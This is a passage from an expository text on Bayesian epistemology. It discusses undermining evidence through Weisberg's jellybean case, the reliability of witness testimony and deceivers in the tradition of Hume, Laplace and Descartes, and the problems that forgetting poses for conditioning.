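Suppose an instrument has a 90% chance of being sound, with the error rates of the sound trial above. Otherwise it is biased and gives a positive report 99% of the time, whatever the truth. An agent who starts with credence 0.5 in a hypothesis and tests it repeatedly with this instrument will reach 0.85 after one positive report and 0.87 after two. If the first ten reports are all positive, the credence falls to 0.67, and if the first twenty are, it falls to 0.53, because a sound instrument would probably have given at least one negative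 report even if the hypothesis were true. Eight positive reports and two negative ones would have raised the credence to 0.998, since the biased instrument would hardly ever give two negatives in ten.

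## Illusions and evidence that is later undermined

In most of the instrument examples, the scientist allowed for a fault before taking a reading, but people often learn of a problem only afterwards. Weisberg (2009), in *Commutativity or Holism?*, describes someone who becomes confident that a jellybean is red because it looks red. Then they notice that the lamps seem to have a red tint. A white bean would look red under such lamps too, so they should return to roughly the confidence they had before they looked.

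Undermining evidence removes the support an observation gave to a conclusion without being evidence against that conclusion. If a bean looks red, learning that the lamp is red removes that support, but it is no reason to think that the bean is white or green. A label saying that the bag holds only green beans would be what philosophers call rebutting evidence, because it is a reason to think that the bean is green. Weisberg argues that neither conditioning nor Jeffrey's rule can handle undermining evidence properly.

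### Why the lamp makes no difference

Let R be "the bean is red" and L be "the lamp is red", and let P and Q be the observer's credences before and after looking at the bean. Before looking, the observer regards R and L as independent, so P(R | L) = P(R). The bean then looks red, and the observer applies Jeffrey's rule to the partition of R and not-R. The difficulty follows in four steps.

1. Independence holds in both directions, so P(L | R) and P(L | not R) both equal P(L).
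2. Jeffrey's rule is rigid, so the look does not change credences conditional on the bean's color. Q(L | R) and Q(L | not R) therefore also equal P(L).
3. Q(L) is a weighted average of those two numbers, so it equals P(L) as well.
4. The lamp and the bean are therefore still independent after the look, and Q(R | L) = Q(R).

If looking at the bean raised the observer's credence that it is red from 0.1 to 0.9, that credence stays at 0.9 when the observer learns about the lamp. It could fall only if the observer had thought from the start that red lamps and red beans tend not to occur together, in which case the lamp would be rebutting evidence. If the observer instead conditioned on "the bean is red", learning about the lamp would also leave the credence unchanged, because a claim with credence 1 is independent of every other claim.

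The proof also rules out changes in the other direction. As Miller (2016) mentions in *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*, someone who learns that their color vision is unusually reliable should become more confident in what they saw, but rigidity prevents this.

### Weisberg's dilemma

Weisberg presents the difficulty as a conflict between two requirements. One is commutativity, which says that the order of two observations should not affect the conclusion. Weisberg needs this to hold only in some cases. Order matters when someone sees a traffic light red at one time and green at another, but not when they see and hear the rain on their window. It doesn't matter in the bean and lamp examples either.

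The other requirement is confirmational holism, the view that the support an experience gives to a claim always depends on background beliefs, so there is always some further belief that would remove that support.

Suppose the observer always conditions on "the bean is red" when the bean looks red. The order in which they see the bean and the lamp then makes no difference, but an observer who already knows about the lamp still becomes certain that the bean is red. Suppose instead that they condition on "the bean is red" when they have no doubts about the lamp, and otherwise only on "the bean looks red". Now their background beliefs affect the result, but so does the order. Someone who sees the bean first ends up certain that it is red, and someone who sees the lamp first does not.

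Jeffrey's rule leads to the same choice. Suppose a look at a bean raises an observer's credence that it is red from 0.1 to 0.9, which multiplies the odds by 81. Carl Wagner proved in 2002 that, under mild conditions, two Jeffrey updates give the same result in either order only if each experience multiplies the odds by the same factor in both orders. So if the order is not to affect the result, an observer who notices the lamp first must still multiply the odds by 81 on seeing the bean. They end at 0.9, although they knew beforehand that the bean would look red whatever its color.

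Weisberg concludes that both rules conflict with holism. Even Jeffrey's rule requires that experience can set the credences of some claims without help from other beliefs. A defender of the rules could reject holism, for example by holding that the immediate effects of experience are neither rational nor irrational. Weisberg answers that someone who became more confident in Marxism when they smelled strawberries would surely be making a mistake.

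### Adding the appearance to the model

The natural fix is to treat how the bean looks and what color it is as separate claims. Suppose the bean is red with probability 0.1 and, independently, the lamp is red with probability 0.05. The bean looks red with probability 0.95 if either is red, and with probability 0.02 otherwise. With this small sensor model, the observer can condition on "the bean looks red".

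The probability that the bean looks red is 0.95 × 0.145 + 0.02 × 0.855, or about 0.155. The probability that it is red and also looks red is 0.095, so seeing it look red raises the credence that it is red to 0.095 / 0.155, or about 0.61. The table compares this update with applying Jeffrey's rule to the color alone, using 0.61 as the input.

| Possibility | Before the look | After conditioning on the red look | After Jeffrey's rule on color |
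|---|---|---|---|
| Red bean, red lamp | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Red bean, ordinary lamp | 0.095 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Other bean, red lamp | 0.045 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Other bean, ordinary lamp | 0.855 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

When the observer learns that the lamp is red, only the two rows with a red lamp remain. If the observer had conditioned on how the bean looked, the "other bean" row is now nine times as probable as the "red bean" row, so the credence in a red bean returns to 0.1. If the observer had used Jeffrey's rule instead, the credence stays at 0.61.

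The two updates differ only if the bean is not red. In that case, something other than its color must have made it look red, most likely a red lamp. Conditioning on the bean's looking red therefore raises the credence in a red lamp, given that the bean is not red, from 0.05 to 0.71, while applying Jeffrey's rule to its color leaves that credence at 0.05.

The order no longer matters either. An observer who notices the lamp first stays at 0.1, like Schwarz's robot under its red lamp. The look multiplies the odds of a red bean by about 14 for someone who doesn't know about the lamp and by 1 for someone who does. This is compatible with Wagner's theorem, because the theorem assumes that the look affects the observer's opinion about the lamp only through the bean's color, whereas here it changes the observer's opinion of both.

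The model also allows for degrees of undermining. Suppose the tint is weak and makes a bean of another color look red only 40% of the time. Seeing the bean look red raises the credence that it is red to 0.73, and learning about the lamp lowers it to 0.21 rather than 0.1. Or suppose the tint is strong, as before, but the observer is only 80% sure that the lamp is tinted. Their credence that the bean is red should be 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.84, or about 0.25, where 0.84 is the credence if the lamp is ordinary.

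### The doubt one level up

This repair makes the observer certain that the bean looked red. Weisberg then imagines a neurology lab calling to tell the observer that they are a poor judge of their own color experiences. A holist thinks the call should make the observer less sure that the bean looked red to them.

Before the observer looks, how the bean will look is independent of how well they judge appearances. The earlier proof therefore applies, with "the bean looks red" in place of "the bean is red". The observer stays certain that the bean looks red, and their credence that it is red stays at 0.61.

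They can repair the model in the same way, by adding a claim about their own judgment. Suppose there is a 2% chance that they are a poor judge, in which case they have a 50% chance of judging that a bean looks red, however it looks. Otherwise they are always right. When they judge that the bean looks red, they become about 95% confident that it does and 58% confident that it is red. If they then believe the neurologist, these figures return to their starting values of 15% and 10%.

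But the observer is now certain that they made the judgment, and someone could question that too. Gallow (2014), in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, says that retreating to appearances merely "moves the bump in the carpet". Whatever claim the observer conditions on, a holist will describe a discovery that should undermine it.

In practice, two or three levels would probably cover any doubt an observer has reason to take seriously. Schwarz's robot also suggests a way to end the series of levels. The robot is certain only of a tag that doesn't describe how anything looks, so a neurologist would have nothing to correct. A fault in its vision is one more hypothesis about the world, and learning of the fault changes what the tag supports.

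A more practical limitation is that the observer has to include each possible underminer in advance. Someone who had never thought of tinted lamps would have no rows for them in the table, just as the OPERA group's error estimate did not cover a badly connected cable.

### Whether the wrong partition was used

Several philosophers reply that Weisberg misapplied Jeffrey's rule. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, argues that rigidity clearly fails for the partition Weisberg uses, and that with a suitable partition later evidence can undermine a look in the way Weisberg demands. The numbers above support the first claim, because the look should change the credence in a red lamp given that the bean isn't red. The observer therefore should not have applied Jeffrey's rule to color alone. Lange (2024), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization Permits Undermining*, also denies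 that Weisberg's argument shows any conflict between the rule and undermining.

Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, explains that the color partition leaves out why the person's confidence changed. In his example, Sophia looks at a sock, and her credence that it is red rises from 0.1 to 0.9. If that is the only direct effect of the experience, she has learned nothing about why her confidence rose. For all she believes, the cause could have been eyesight, testimony, clairvoyance or a lapse of rationality, so she has no reason to lower her confidence when she hears about the lighting. If a friend had told her the color by phone, for example, the lamps in her room would be irrelevant.

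Huber concludes that the case may limit where Jeffrey's rule applies but does not show that the rule is wrong. That seems correct, but the limit is severe. According to Miller, Weisberg answers that almost everything people perceive can be undermined, so a rule that did not apply in such cases would hardly ever apply. Even Jeffrey's tablecloth example would need a finer partition, because the light might have been tinted as well as dim.

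Miller accepts that the rule has to cover these cases and shows how it can. In Jeffrey's own account, when an experience affects several claims at once, the partition consists of every combination of them. Suppose a glimpse of a ball leaves someone 70% confident that it is red and 90% confident that it is spherical. Their confidence that it is both could be anything from 60% to 70%, so they have to set it separately, which also determines how strongly the two claims depend on each other. Miller uses this freedom to include the underminer. If the observer enters all four values from the third column of the table, Jeffrey's rule gives the right results for the bean and the lamp.

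However, the rule then no longer explains those results. Weisberg objects that an updating rule is supposed to determine how an experience combines with beliefs about optics, but here the observer must work this out before applying the rule. The partition also grows quickly, reaching 2,048 members with ten possible underminers and one claim about color.

Miller concedes the loss of explanatory power but argues that Bayesians already accept a similar loss. The laws of probability do not imply that green emeralds support "all emeralds are green" more than "all emeralds are green if first observed before 2100 and blue otherwise". The starting credences have to favor the ordinary hypothesis, and nothing in the formal theory ensures that they do.

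The comparison is fair, but starting credences only have to be reasonable once, whereas Miller's observer needs new inputs for every experience. When the observer conditions on an explicit appearance, the prior contains the judgments about lamps and eyesight, and the rule applies them to each new look. This method is better whenever someone can describe how the bean looked, though Miller's version is still useful when they cannot.

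### Gallow's rule for theory-dependent evidence

Gallow takes holism seriously and proposes a new rule. On this view, a red look doesn't simply provide the evidence that something is red. It provides that evidence if the lighting is normal, and no evidence about color if the lighting is deceptive. The observer divides their credences among the background theories, conditions within each theory on what the evidence would be if that theory were true, and then adds up the results:

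new P(H) = P(H | T1 and E1) × P(T1) + P(H | T2 and E2) × P(T2) + ...

In Gallow's example, Sabeen sees a cube that she thinks is equally likely to be red or green. She is 90% confident that the lighting is normal and 10% confident that it is a trick light, which is as likely to make the cube look red as green. When the cube looks red, her credence that it is red rises to 1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.95. If she then learns that the light is a trick light, her credence returns to 0.5.

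Sabeen can't get the same result by conditioning on "if the lighting is normal, the cube is red". That would raise her credence in the trick light from 10% to 18%, although the cube is no more likely to look red under the trick light than under normal lighting. Her credence would rise by the same amount if the cube looked green, so she could predict the increase before looking. A bookmaker could then take $9 from her whatever color she saw, by charging her $99 beforehand for a bet that pays $110 if the lighting is normal and buying it back for $90 afterwards.

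In its simple form, Gallow's rule never changes credences in the background theories, so seeing something that looks red could not make anyone suspect a red lamp. Its results can also depend on the order of experiences. Gallow removes this dependence by having the agent keep their original credences and apply the rule to all the evidence collected so far, but their current credences then no longer sum up what they have learned.

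Gallow lets background theories gain or lose credence according to how well they predicted the evidence they share. In the jellybean case, the ordinary-lamp and red-lamp theories share the evidence that the bean looked red. With the numbers used earlier, the extended rule raises the credence in a red lamp to 0.31, the same as conditioning on the bean's looking red. But it raises the credence in a red bean to 0.72, rather than the 0.61 that conditioning gives, because it makes the observer certain that the bean is red if the lamp is ordinary. This leaves out the 2% of cases in which a bean of another color looks red in ordinary light.

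Miller generalizes this objection in *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* (2019). Someone who looks at a cloth by candlelight may know everything relevant about the light and their eyes and still reasonably be unsure of the color. Gallow's rule makes them certain of it. A defender could add "my eyes misled me this time" as another background theory, but each independent source of error at least doubles the number of theories, so the rule soon needs partitions as large as Miller's.

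Miller also objects that the rule limits how much someone can learn from how something looks. If they begin 50% confident that the lamp is red and 20% confident that a hat is red, seeing the hat look red once cannot make them more than 60% confident that it is red. Philosophers who follow G. E. Moore hold that experience can justify much greater confidence, even in someone who has not ruled out an illusion. But the limit seems right in this case, because the hat's looking red shouldn't settle its color when there is a 50% chance that the lamp is making everything look red.

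Huber and Miller both show that Gallow's rule is a special case of Jeffrey's rule, applied to combinations of a background theory and its evidence. Miller adds that Gallow's rule is rigid with respect to those combinations. It therefore still has the limits of rigid updating, but it calculates weights that the observer must supply when using Jeffrey's rule.

### Yablo's active conditioning

Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, gives up rigidity with respect to the claim learned. His reason is a case in which Al and Betty each toss a fair coin, and someone learns that at least one landed heads. Conditioning on that claim gives a probability of 1/3 that both did, which is correct if a sign merely announces the fact. But suppose the person sees one coin land heads, without knowing whose it is, while the other is still in the air behind a curtain. The hidden coin has an even chance of heads,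 so the probability of two heads is 1/2.

In both cases the person becomes certain that at least one coin landed heads, but the credences conditional on that claim should differ. Yablo's rule, active conditioning, therefore asks what the learning event may have shown. It is a weighted average:

new P(H) = sum of [new P(the event showed exactly F) × old P(H | the event showed exactly F)],

with one term for each F that the event may have shown. The person who saw a coin divides their credence equally between having seen Al's heads and having seen Betty's. Either would make two heads 50% likely, so the answer is 1/2.

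A traditional Bayesian such as Lindley might reply that the person should also condition on how the evidence came about. Yablo grants that this can produce the right numbers but doubts that anyone could describe the circumstances fully enough, or know in advance what each description would support.

Yablo does not discuss undermining, but the rule can represent the jellybean case. The look may have shown the observer that the bean was red, or only that it looked red. Using the figures from the table, the observer could give the first possibility a credence of 0.58 and the second the remaining 0.42. Under the second, the bean has about a 7% chance of being red, so the observer's total credence that it is red is 0.61. A look under a red lamp cannot show the bean's color, so learning about the lamp rules out the first possibility and returns the credence that the bean is red to 0.1.

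However, the weights in this calculation come from the explicit-appearance model, and Yablo agrees that no general algorithm can supply them. Active conditioning also has the form of Jeffrey's rule applied to claims about what the event showed, so it is rigid with respect to those claims. If the observer had thought beforehand that a fault in their judgment was independent of what the look would show, learning of it would not change their mind about what the look had shown.

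Yablo's proposal also gives up the principle that logically equivalent claims are equally good evidence. "Your ankle is sprained, or sprained and broken" is true in exactly the same circumstances as "your ankle is sprained". In one of Yablo's examples, hearing the longer sentence from a doctor raises the patient's credence in a break from 0.5 to 0.75, while the shorter one leaves it at 0.5. The increase is sensible, because the doctor chose to mention a break. But the patient could reach the same credence by conditioning on the fact that the doctor used those words, if they have a view about when doctors say such things.

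## Witnesses and deceivers

Witnesses choose what to report, and some gain by being believed. Anyone judging a report therefore has to consider why the witness made it, just as a patient who hears a doctor mention a break has to consider why the doctor chose those words. Knowing how often a witness is right is not enough to decide how far to believe a particular report.

### A witness to a lottery

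Suppose a lottery has 10,000 tickets, and a witness who is right 99% of the time says that ticket 267 won. Either ticket 267 won and the witness reported it correctly, or another ticket won and the witness wrongly named 267.

The probability that ticket 267 won and the witness reported it correctly is 1/10,000 × 0.99, or 99 in a million. The probability that another ticket won and the witness wrongly named 267 depends on how often the witness names 267 when making an error. If the witness is equally likely to name any of the 9,999 losing tickets, this probability is 9,999/10,000 × 0.01 × 1/9,999, or 1 in a million. The report is then 99% credible.

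But suppose the witness owns ticket 267 and gains if people think it won, so every false report names it. The factor of 1/9,999 drops out, and the second probability rises to almost 10,000 in a million. The report now has about a 1% chance of being true, although the witness is still right 99% of the time.

| Share of false reports that name ticket 267 | Credence that ticket 267 won |
|---|---|
| 1 in 9,999 (errors fall evenly) | 99% |
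| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% |
| All of them | 1% |

Malfunction and deception differ mainly in which false reports they produce. A careless clerk's mistakes are unrelated to who holds which ticket, while a deceiver's false reports are concentrated on claims that benefit the deceiver. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a clerk may confuse 267 with 261 more often than with 9,408. In both cases, the listener needs to know how likely this particular false report was.

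### Hume's maxim and Price's reply

The Scottish philosopher David Hume raised the problem in "Of Miracles", published in 1748. He held that testimony has less force the more unusual the event it reports. His maxim was that testimony cannot establish a miracle unless the testimony's falsehood "would be more miraculous, than the fact".

In *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, Millican tests the maxim on improbable events in general. The maxim works for a yes-or-no medical test for a rare condition. As with the cancer test described earlier, a wrong result is more probable than the condition, so it is correct to follow the maxim and not believe a positive result.

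Hume's maxim fails for a newspaper that reports lottery results. If the newspaper is wrong 1% of the time and reports that ticket 267 won, an error is a hundred times as probable as a win for that ticket. Under the maxim, the ticket's owner should reject the report, and so should the owner of any other winning ticket. Hume overlooked that a report can be false in many ways, and that most false reports would have named some other ticket.

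Richard Price, who had prepared Bayes's essay for publication, made the opposite mistake. He argued that testimony goes wrong only because witnesses intend to deceive or are deceived. He thought that if a kind of testimony is wrong one time in ten, it gives a probability of 9/10 to any event it reports, however improbable the event was beforehand. That is right for the lottery when errors are spread evenly, but badly wrong for the medical test. As Millican points out, Price treated the probability that a witness will report truly as the probability that a given report is true.

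In the 1780s the French mathematician Condorcet had a formula that combined the two considerations. If an event has probability u and the witness tells the truth with probability t, then

P(event | report) = ut / [ut + (1 − u)(1 − t)].

For ticket 267 this gives 1%, the same as for the witness who owns the ticket, because the formula allows only one way of being wrong. Condorcet avoided that result by comparing an event with one specific alternative instead of all of them together. Any one card is as likely to be drawn as any other, so its "proper probability" is 1/2. Putting 1/2 into the formula gives back t, here 99%. Condorcet thought this distinction explained why philosophers disagreed about testimony for extraordinary facts. But his method works only if the witness is equally likely to give any of the wrong answers.

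### Laplace's four cases

Pierre-Simon Laplace worked through both kinds of question in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). Someone draws one of a thousand numbers from an urn, and a witness who deceives one time in ten says it was number 79. If the witness is equally likely to name any of the wrong numbers when lying, the report is 90% credible. If the urn instead holds 999 black balls and one white one, and the same witness says the white ball was drawn, the report is less than 1% credible, because a witness who lies about a black ball can only say it was white.

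Laplace also considered a witness who has bet on number 79 and would name it in one out of nine lies. This lowers the credibility of the report from 90% to 7.5%. The bet also makes the witness more eager to report 79 when it does come up, but even if they always did so, the figure would rise only to about 8.3%.

So far we have assumed that the witness always sees the draw correctly. In the more technical *Théorie Analytique des Probabilités*, Laplace separates lying from being mistaken, which gives four cases. Suppose the witness is honest with probability 0.9 and, independently, sees the draw correctly with probability 0.9.

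| Case | Probability | Report about black or white | Report of a number from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 0.81 | True | True |
| Honest but mistaken | 0.09 | False | False |
| Lying but correct about the draw | 0.09 | False | False |
| Lying and mistaken | 0.01 | True | Nearly always false |

With only two colors, a witness who misreads the draw and then lies about it tells the truth by accident. The witness therefore tells the truth with probability 0.82, but a report of the white ball has about a 0.45% chance of being true. With a thousand numbers, a witness who misreads the draw and then lies almost never names the right number, and a report of number 79 has an 81% chance of being true.

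These formulas assume that a mistaken or lying witness is equally likely to report any of the wrong numbers. Laplace admitted that some numbers look alike and that liars have motives, but thought it would be very hard to include such details in a formula. This limitation is serious because those details can change the answer from 99% to 1%.

### The modern dispute over miracles

The philosopher of science John Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), argues that Hume's case is mostly borrowed from others and has little merit where it is original. Earman, who has no wish to defend Christianity, objects that Hume wanted a single argument to discredit all miracle reports, and that no such argument exists. A good theory of evidence must allow that testimony could establish even a resurrection, while giving little credence to most or all of the miracles people have actually reported.

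*A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (Palonen, 2016) summarizes Earman's point about lotteries. When a witness says that John Doe won, the listener should ask how likely the witness was to wrongly name John Doe in particular, as well as how often witnesses are wrong in general.

Millican agrees that Hume's maxim is wrong but defends the insight behind it, that people should take an event's prior probability into account. Under the revised maxim, testimony can raise an improbable event's probability above one half only if a false report of the event, supposing it did not happen, would be even less probable than the event. This gives the right answer in both lottery cases. If errors fall evenly across the tickets, the probability of a false report of ticket 267 is one in a million, well below the ticket's one in 10,000 chance of winning. If the witness owns the ticket, the probability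 of a false report is one in a hundred, well above that chance.

The revised maxim cannot dismiss miracles in general, because applying it requires an estimate of how often people would falsely report an event of that kind. The second part of Hume's essay helps with this estimate by describing people's love of wonder and their temptation to lie for a religious cause. Millican argues that the long record of miracle stories that failed under scrutiny justifies rejecting a new one, rather than the law of nature that the miracle would break, since Christians also believe that the dead normally stay dead. Testimony could still establish a miracle in principle. If ships from many countries had independently brought news that the stars had moved to spell out a verse from the Gospel of John, the news would be hard to doubt.

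In *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*, McGrew objects to judging a report by the failure of vaguely similar ones. The strength of a particular testimony is its Bayes factor, or likelihood ratio, which depends on many details of the case. A single reliability number for each witness can't capture these details, as the lottery shows. But a listener who knows few details has to start from the record of similar reports, much as someone with an untested thermometer starts from how often such thermometers fail. The details can then change the estimate substantially.

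Palonen's own model uses a single number for the reliability of witnesses, estimated from many reports that all describe a common event. The agreement among these reports suggests both that the uncommon event is rare and that witnesses seldom err. The two effects nearly balance, so a single report of the uncommon event is about 50% credible, however many ordinary reports there are. Adding three reports of the uncommon event that proved false lowers the figure only to about 20%.

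The result depends on assuming that people falsely report common and uncommon events at the same rate. Palonen suspects that nobody could justify a higher rate for uncommon events, but people who invent stories have little reason to invent dull ones. If false reports are mostly about extraordinary events, a million truthful reports of ordinary days do little to support one extraordinary story.

### The man who met everyone

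A witness can also lose credibility because of what they say. Robert Fogelin, a defender of Hume, imagined a man named Henry who keeps telling his friends that he has met celebrities. Henry says he sat next to Desmond Tutu on a plane, got stuck in an elevator with Cindy Crawford and fell in with Osama bin Laden at a disco in Beirut. One such story is believable, but after several his friends stop believing any of them. Fogelin concluded that extreme improbability is enough to discredit testimony, and that miracle reports should be discredited for the same reason.

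McGrew assigns a prior probability of 1% to each meeting and 1% to the hypothesis that Henry is an extravagant liar. McGrew also assumes that Henry tells a given story with probability 0.8 if it happened or if he is such a liar, and never otherwise.

| Stories told | Credence that Henry is a liar | Credence in the first meeting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| One | 50% | 50% |
| Two | 99% | 2% |
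| Three | 99.99% | 1% |

The first story makes both the meeting and the lie more probable, because it rules out what everyone had assumed, that Henry is honest and met nobody. So testimony can damage a witness's reputation and still support what they say. Each later story makes it more probable that Henry is a liar, but supports only the meeting it describes. By the third story, Henry's word barely affects whether his friends believe a meeting took place.

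Testimony about a single event differs less from testimony about several events than McGrew suggests. McGrew argues that none of this applies to a single event, because one report cannot keep adding support to the hypothesis of a lie. But suppose Henry tells only one story, with a prior of one in a million, the same as for the three meetings together. If, as before, a liar would tell it with probability 0.8, the credence that Henry is lying by nature rises to 99.99% after this one report. The credence in the story is 0.01%, the same as the credence in McGrew's version that all three meetings took place.

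Fogelin is therefore right that a single very improbable report can destroy trust in a witness, but McGrew is also right that the testimony is still some evidence, since it raises the probability to 0.01%, a hundred times the prior. Both versions depend heavily on the 0.8. A liar could tell many other stories, and if a liar was unlikely to choose this one, the report deserves much more credence.

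### When witnesses agree

If witnesses are independent, each report multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio. In one example in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, two witnesses say that number 2 was drawn from an urn of a hundred numbers. One tells the truth 90% of the time and the other 70%. Their agreement makes it about 99.95% probable that number 2 was drawn, because two liars would rarely pick the same wrong number by chance.

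Laplace notes that this probability is much lower if the liars could talk to each other. If the chance that both lie is still 3%, but they always agree on a number first, the probability of number 2 falls to 95%. If they have also chosen number 2 in advance because they profit from it, the probability falls to 17.5%. Real collusion would probably lower it further, since conspirators are likely to lie together more than 3% of the time.

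Even a small chance of conspiracy limits how much agreement among witnesses can prove. The table shows this for the urn with one white ball and 999 black ones, where each witness is right 90% of the time. It compares fully independent witnesses with a group that has a 1% chance of having agreed to say "white" whichever ball is drawn.

| Witnesses who say "white" | Credence if independent | Credence with a 1% chance of conspiracy |
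|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 42% | 6.2% |
| 4 | 87% | 6.1% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 3.4% |

With a 1% chance of conspiracy, the combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed 100, however many witnesses come forward. After the third witness, more agreement lowers the credence, as a long run of positive reports from one instrument did.

A shared source has a similar effect without any dishonesty. If four people sincerely repeat what one person told them, their reports together provide no more evidence than that person's report alone. A listener who counts them as four independent witnesses multiplies the odds by 9 four times instead of once, and becomes 87% confident when the evidence supports less than 1%.

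Reports can also weaken one another when no one has colluded. Laplace describes an urn of a million white balls and another of a million black ones. Someone moves a ball from one urn to the other, then draws a ball from the urn that received it. One witness saw the first ball and another saw the second, and each says the ball was white. Either report alone is 90% credible if the witness is right nine times in ten. But both can be true only if a white ball was moved into the urn of black balls and then drawn back out. The probability that both are true is about 1 in 222,000.

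### How people judge sources

Psychologists have tested whether people reason this way. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked 99 people, most contacted through a Swedish university's mailing lists, to rate how convincing various claims were from 0 to 10. They then learned who had made each claim and rated it again. One claim was that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, and the source was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict.

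Reliable sources raised the ratings by 1.84 points on average, and unreliable ones lowered them by 0.72. Theories disagree about the effect unreliable sources should have. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, an unreliable source's reports are unrelated to the truth, so they should change nothing. In a rival model by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, a source can be worse than random, so its reports can be evidence against what it says. The participants' answers fit Olsson and Angere's model better, though they may have thought that a drug addict who recommends valium has an interest in the claim as well as poor knowledge of medicine.

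Another 131 people rated the sources instead, before and after reading the claims. Expected claims raised a source's perceived reliability by 0.45 points, and unexpected ones lowered it by 1.12. When Collins and colleagues repeated both experiments online with 79 new participants in each, three of the four effects reappeared. The fourth, the drop in reliability after unexpected claims, was only 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from no effect.

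In a third experiment, without any mention of reliability, 416 people read an expected claim, an unexpected claim or nothing, and then rated a neutral second claim from the same source. Participants found the second claim more convincing after an expected first claim than after an unexpected one. Neither group differed clearly from the people who had read no first claim, so it is uncertain whether the expected claim raised trust, the unexpected claim lowered it, or both.

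Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, looked at several sources who agree. In each of two experiments, 100 people read about three economists who said, one after another, that they were completely certain the UK stock market would crash within six months. The participants also read about three biologists who predicted growth in Norway's salmon population. They initially put the probability of the crash at about 30% and of the growth at about 80%.

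Trust in the first economist fell after the crash prediction, then rose as the other two agreed, even though the first had said nothing more. Belief in the crash rose from the start, even while trust in the economist was falling, as could also happen with Henry's first story. Trust in the biologists changed only slightly after they predicted something likely. *Partial source dependence and reliability revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2018) reported much the same pattern in an earlier experiment with 100 people.

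The participants then learned that all three experts had attended the same school. If it was a bad school, they lost confidence in both the experts and the prediction. If it was a good school, they lost much less confidence, and their belief in the salmon's growth did not fall. In the second experiment, participants did not learn how good the school was. Those who read that the experts had attended the same school lost confidence, while those who read that the experts had attended different schools did not. For belief in the crash, however, the direct comparison between the two groups was inconclusive.

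Madsen and colleagues conclude that people are at least qualitatively sensitive to the main features of the Bayesian model. The experiments tested whether confidence moves in the right direction, not whether it moves far enough. Someone could lower their confidence slightly after learning of a shared source and still count the same evidence nearly three times.

### The all-powerful deceiver

In his *Meditations* of 1641, René Descartes imagined a deceiver who could make everything he saw and heard an illusion. Suppose the deceiver gives people exactly the experiences they would have in an ordinary world. Any experience is then as probable under the deceiver as in the ordinary world, so its likelihood ratio is 1. An agent who begins with a credence of 0.001 in the deceiver will still have that credence after a lifetime of observation.

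A sceptic might instead propose a deceiver determined to produce exactly the experiences we have had. This hypothesis gives those experiences a probability of 1, much higher than the ordinary world does, but that alone does not make a deceiver more likely. Suppose a coin is tossed ten times. A fair coin produces any given sequence with probability 1/1,024, so the sequence that occurs favors a deceiver who intended that sequence over a fair coin by a factor of 1,024. But there are 1,024 possible deceivers of this kind, one for each sequence. If the agent initially divided their credence in a deceiver equally among them, the one that fits the tosses began with only 1/1,024 of that credence. The two factors cancel, so the total credence in a deceiver stays the same.

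A clean record is evidence against deception unless the deceiver is perfect. If the deceiver had a 1% chance of slipping up visibly each day, a thousand days without a slip would lower the odds of deception by a factor of about 23,000.

This concedes a good deal to the sceptic in the case of the perfect deceiver. No experiment could count against the hypothesis, and independent witnesses would not help, because the deceiver would be the common source of all their reports. Giving the deceiver any credence also rules out certainty about the world. If the deceiver hypothesis implies that the alarm in the first example was an illusion, an agent with a credence of 0.001 in that hypothesis can be at most 99.9% confident that the alarm sounded.

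A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the probability of the deceiver unchanged, so the sceptic needs a separate reason for giving the hypothesis a high credence to begin with. Ordinary evidence also remains useful, because an alarm still multiplies the odds of a fire by 49.5 on the assumption that the world is ordinary. An agent who accepts only certainties as evidence would have to give up every claim about the outside world, while one with graded confidence gives up only a thousandth of its credence.

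The agent still has to defend the 0.001. A common argument is that the deceiver hypothesis is more complicated, because the deceiver would need a complete plan of an ordinary world to imitate it. The sceptic can reply that the laws of probability do not require simpler hypotheses to have higher priors, and no further experience could settle that disagreement.

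## Memories that may be lost or false

People reason mostly from things they learned earlier, so nearly all their evidence depends on memory. A memory is a little like testimony from an earlier self. It can fail because the person forgets or sincerely remembers something that never happened. Conditioning works badly for both failures, because it changes credences only when an agent learns something and cannot easily lower a credence that has reached 1.

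### Forgetting and drink

The philosopher William Talbott raised the problem of forgetting in 1991. Suppose someone eats spaghetti for dinner and is certain of it, but a year later no longer remembers the meal. If they eat spaghetti one evening in ten, their credence that they had it on that date should now be about 0.1. But conditioning leaves their credence at 1, because they have learned nothing relevant since then.

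Forgetting also conflicts with reflection, the principle that people should defer to the credences they expect to have later. The diner expects that next year their credence in having eaten spaghetti at this meal will be about 0.1, but that is no reason to doubt it while the spaghetti is on the plate. Talbott's other case resembles the earlier one of the drug that makes people confident they can fly. Someone on the way to a party expects to feel confident, after several drinks, that they can drive home safely, but they should not be confident now that they will be able to.

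Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* discusses similar cases and a common fix, which is to defer to a future credence only if one expects neither to lose evidence nor to become irrational. This explains why the diner should now ignore the opinion they will hold next year, but not what they should believe next year or why.

### The road to Shangri-La

In 2003 Frank Arntzenius published a case in which a traveller seems to lose evidence without forgetting anything. Two paths lead to Shangri-La, one by the mountains and one by the sea, and its guardians toss a fair coin to decide which one the traveller takes. Someone who goes by the mountains keeps their memories, but if they go by the sea, the guardians replace their memory of the journey at the gate with a memory of the mountains. The traveller knows all this in advance.

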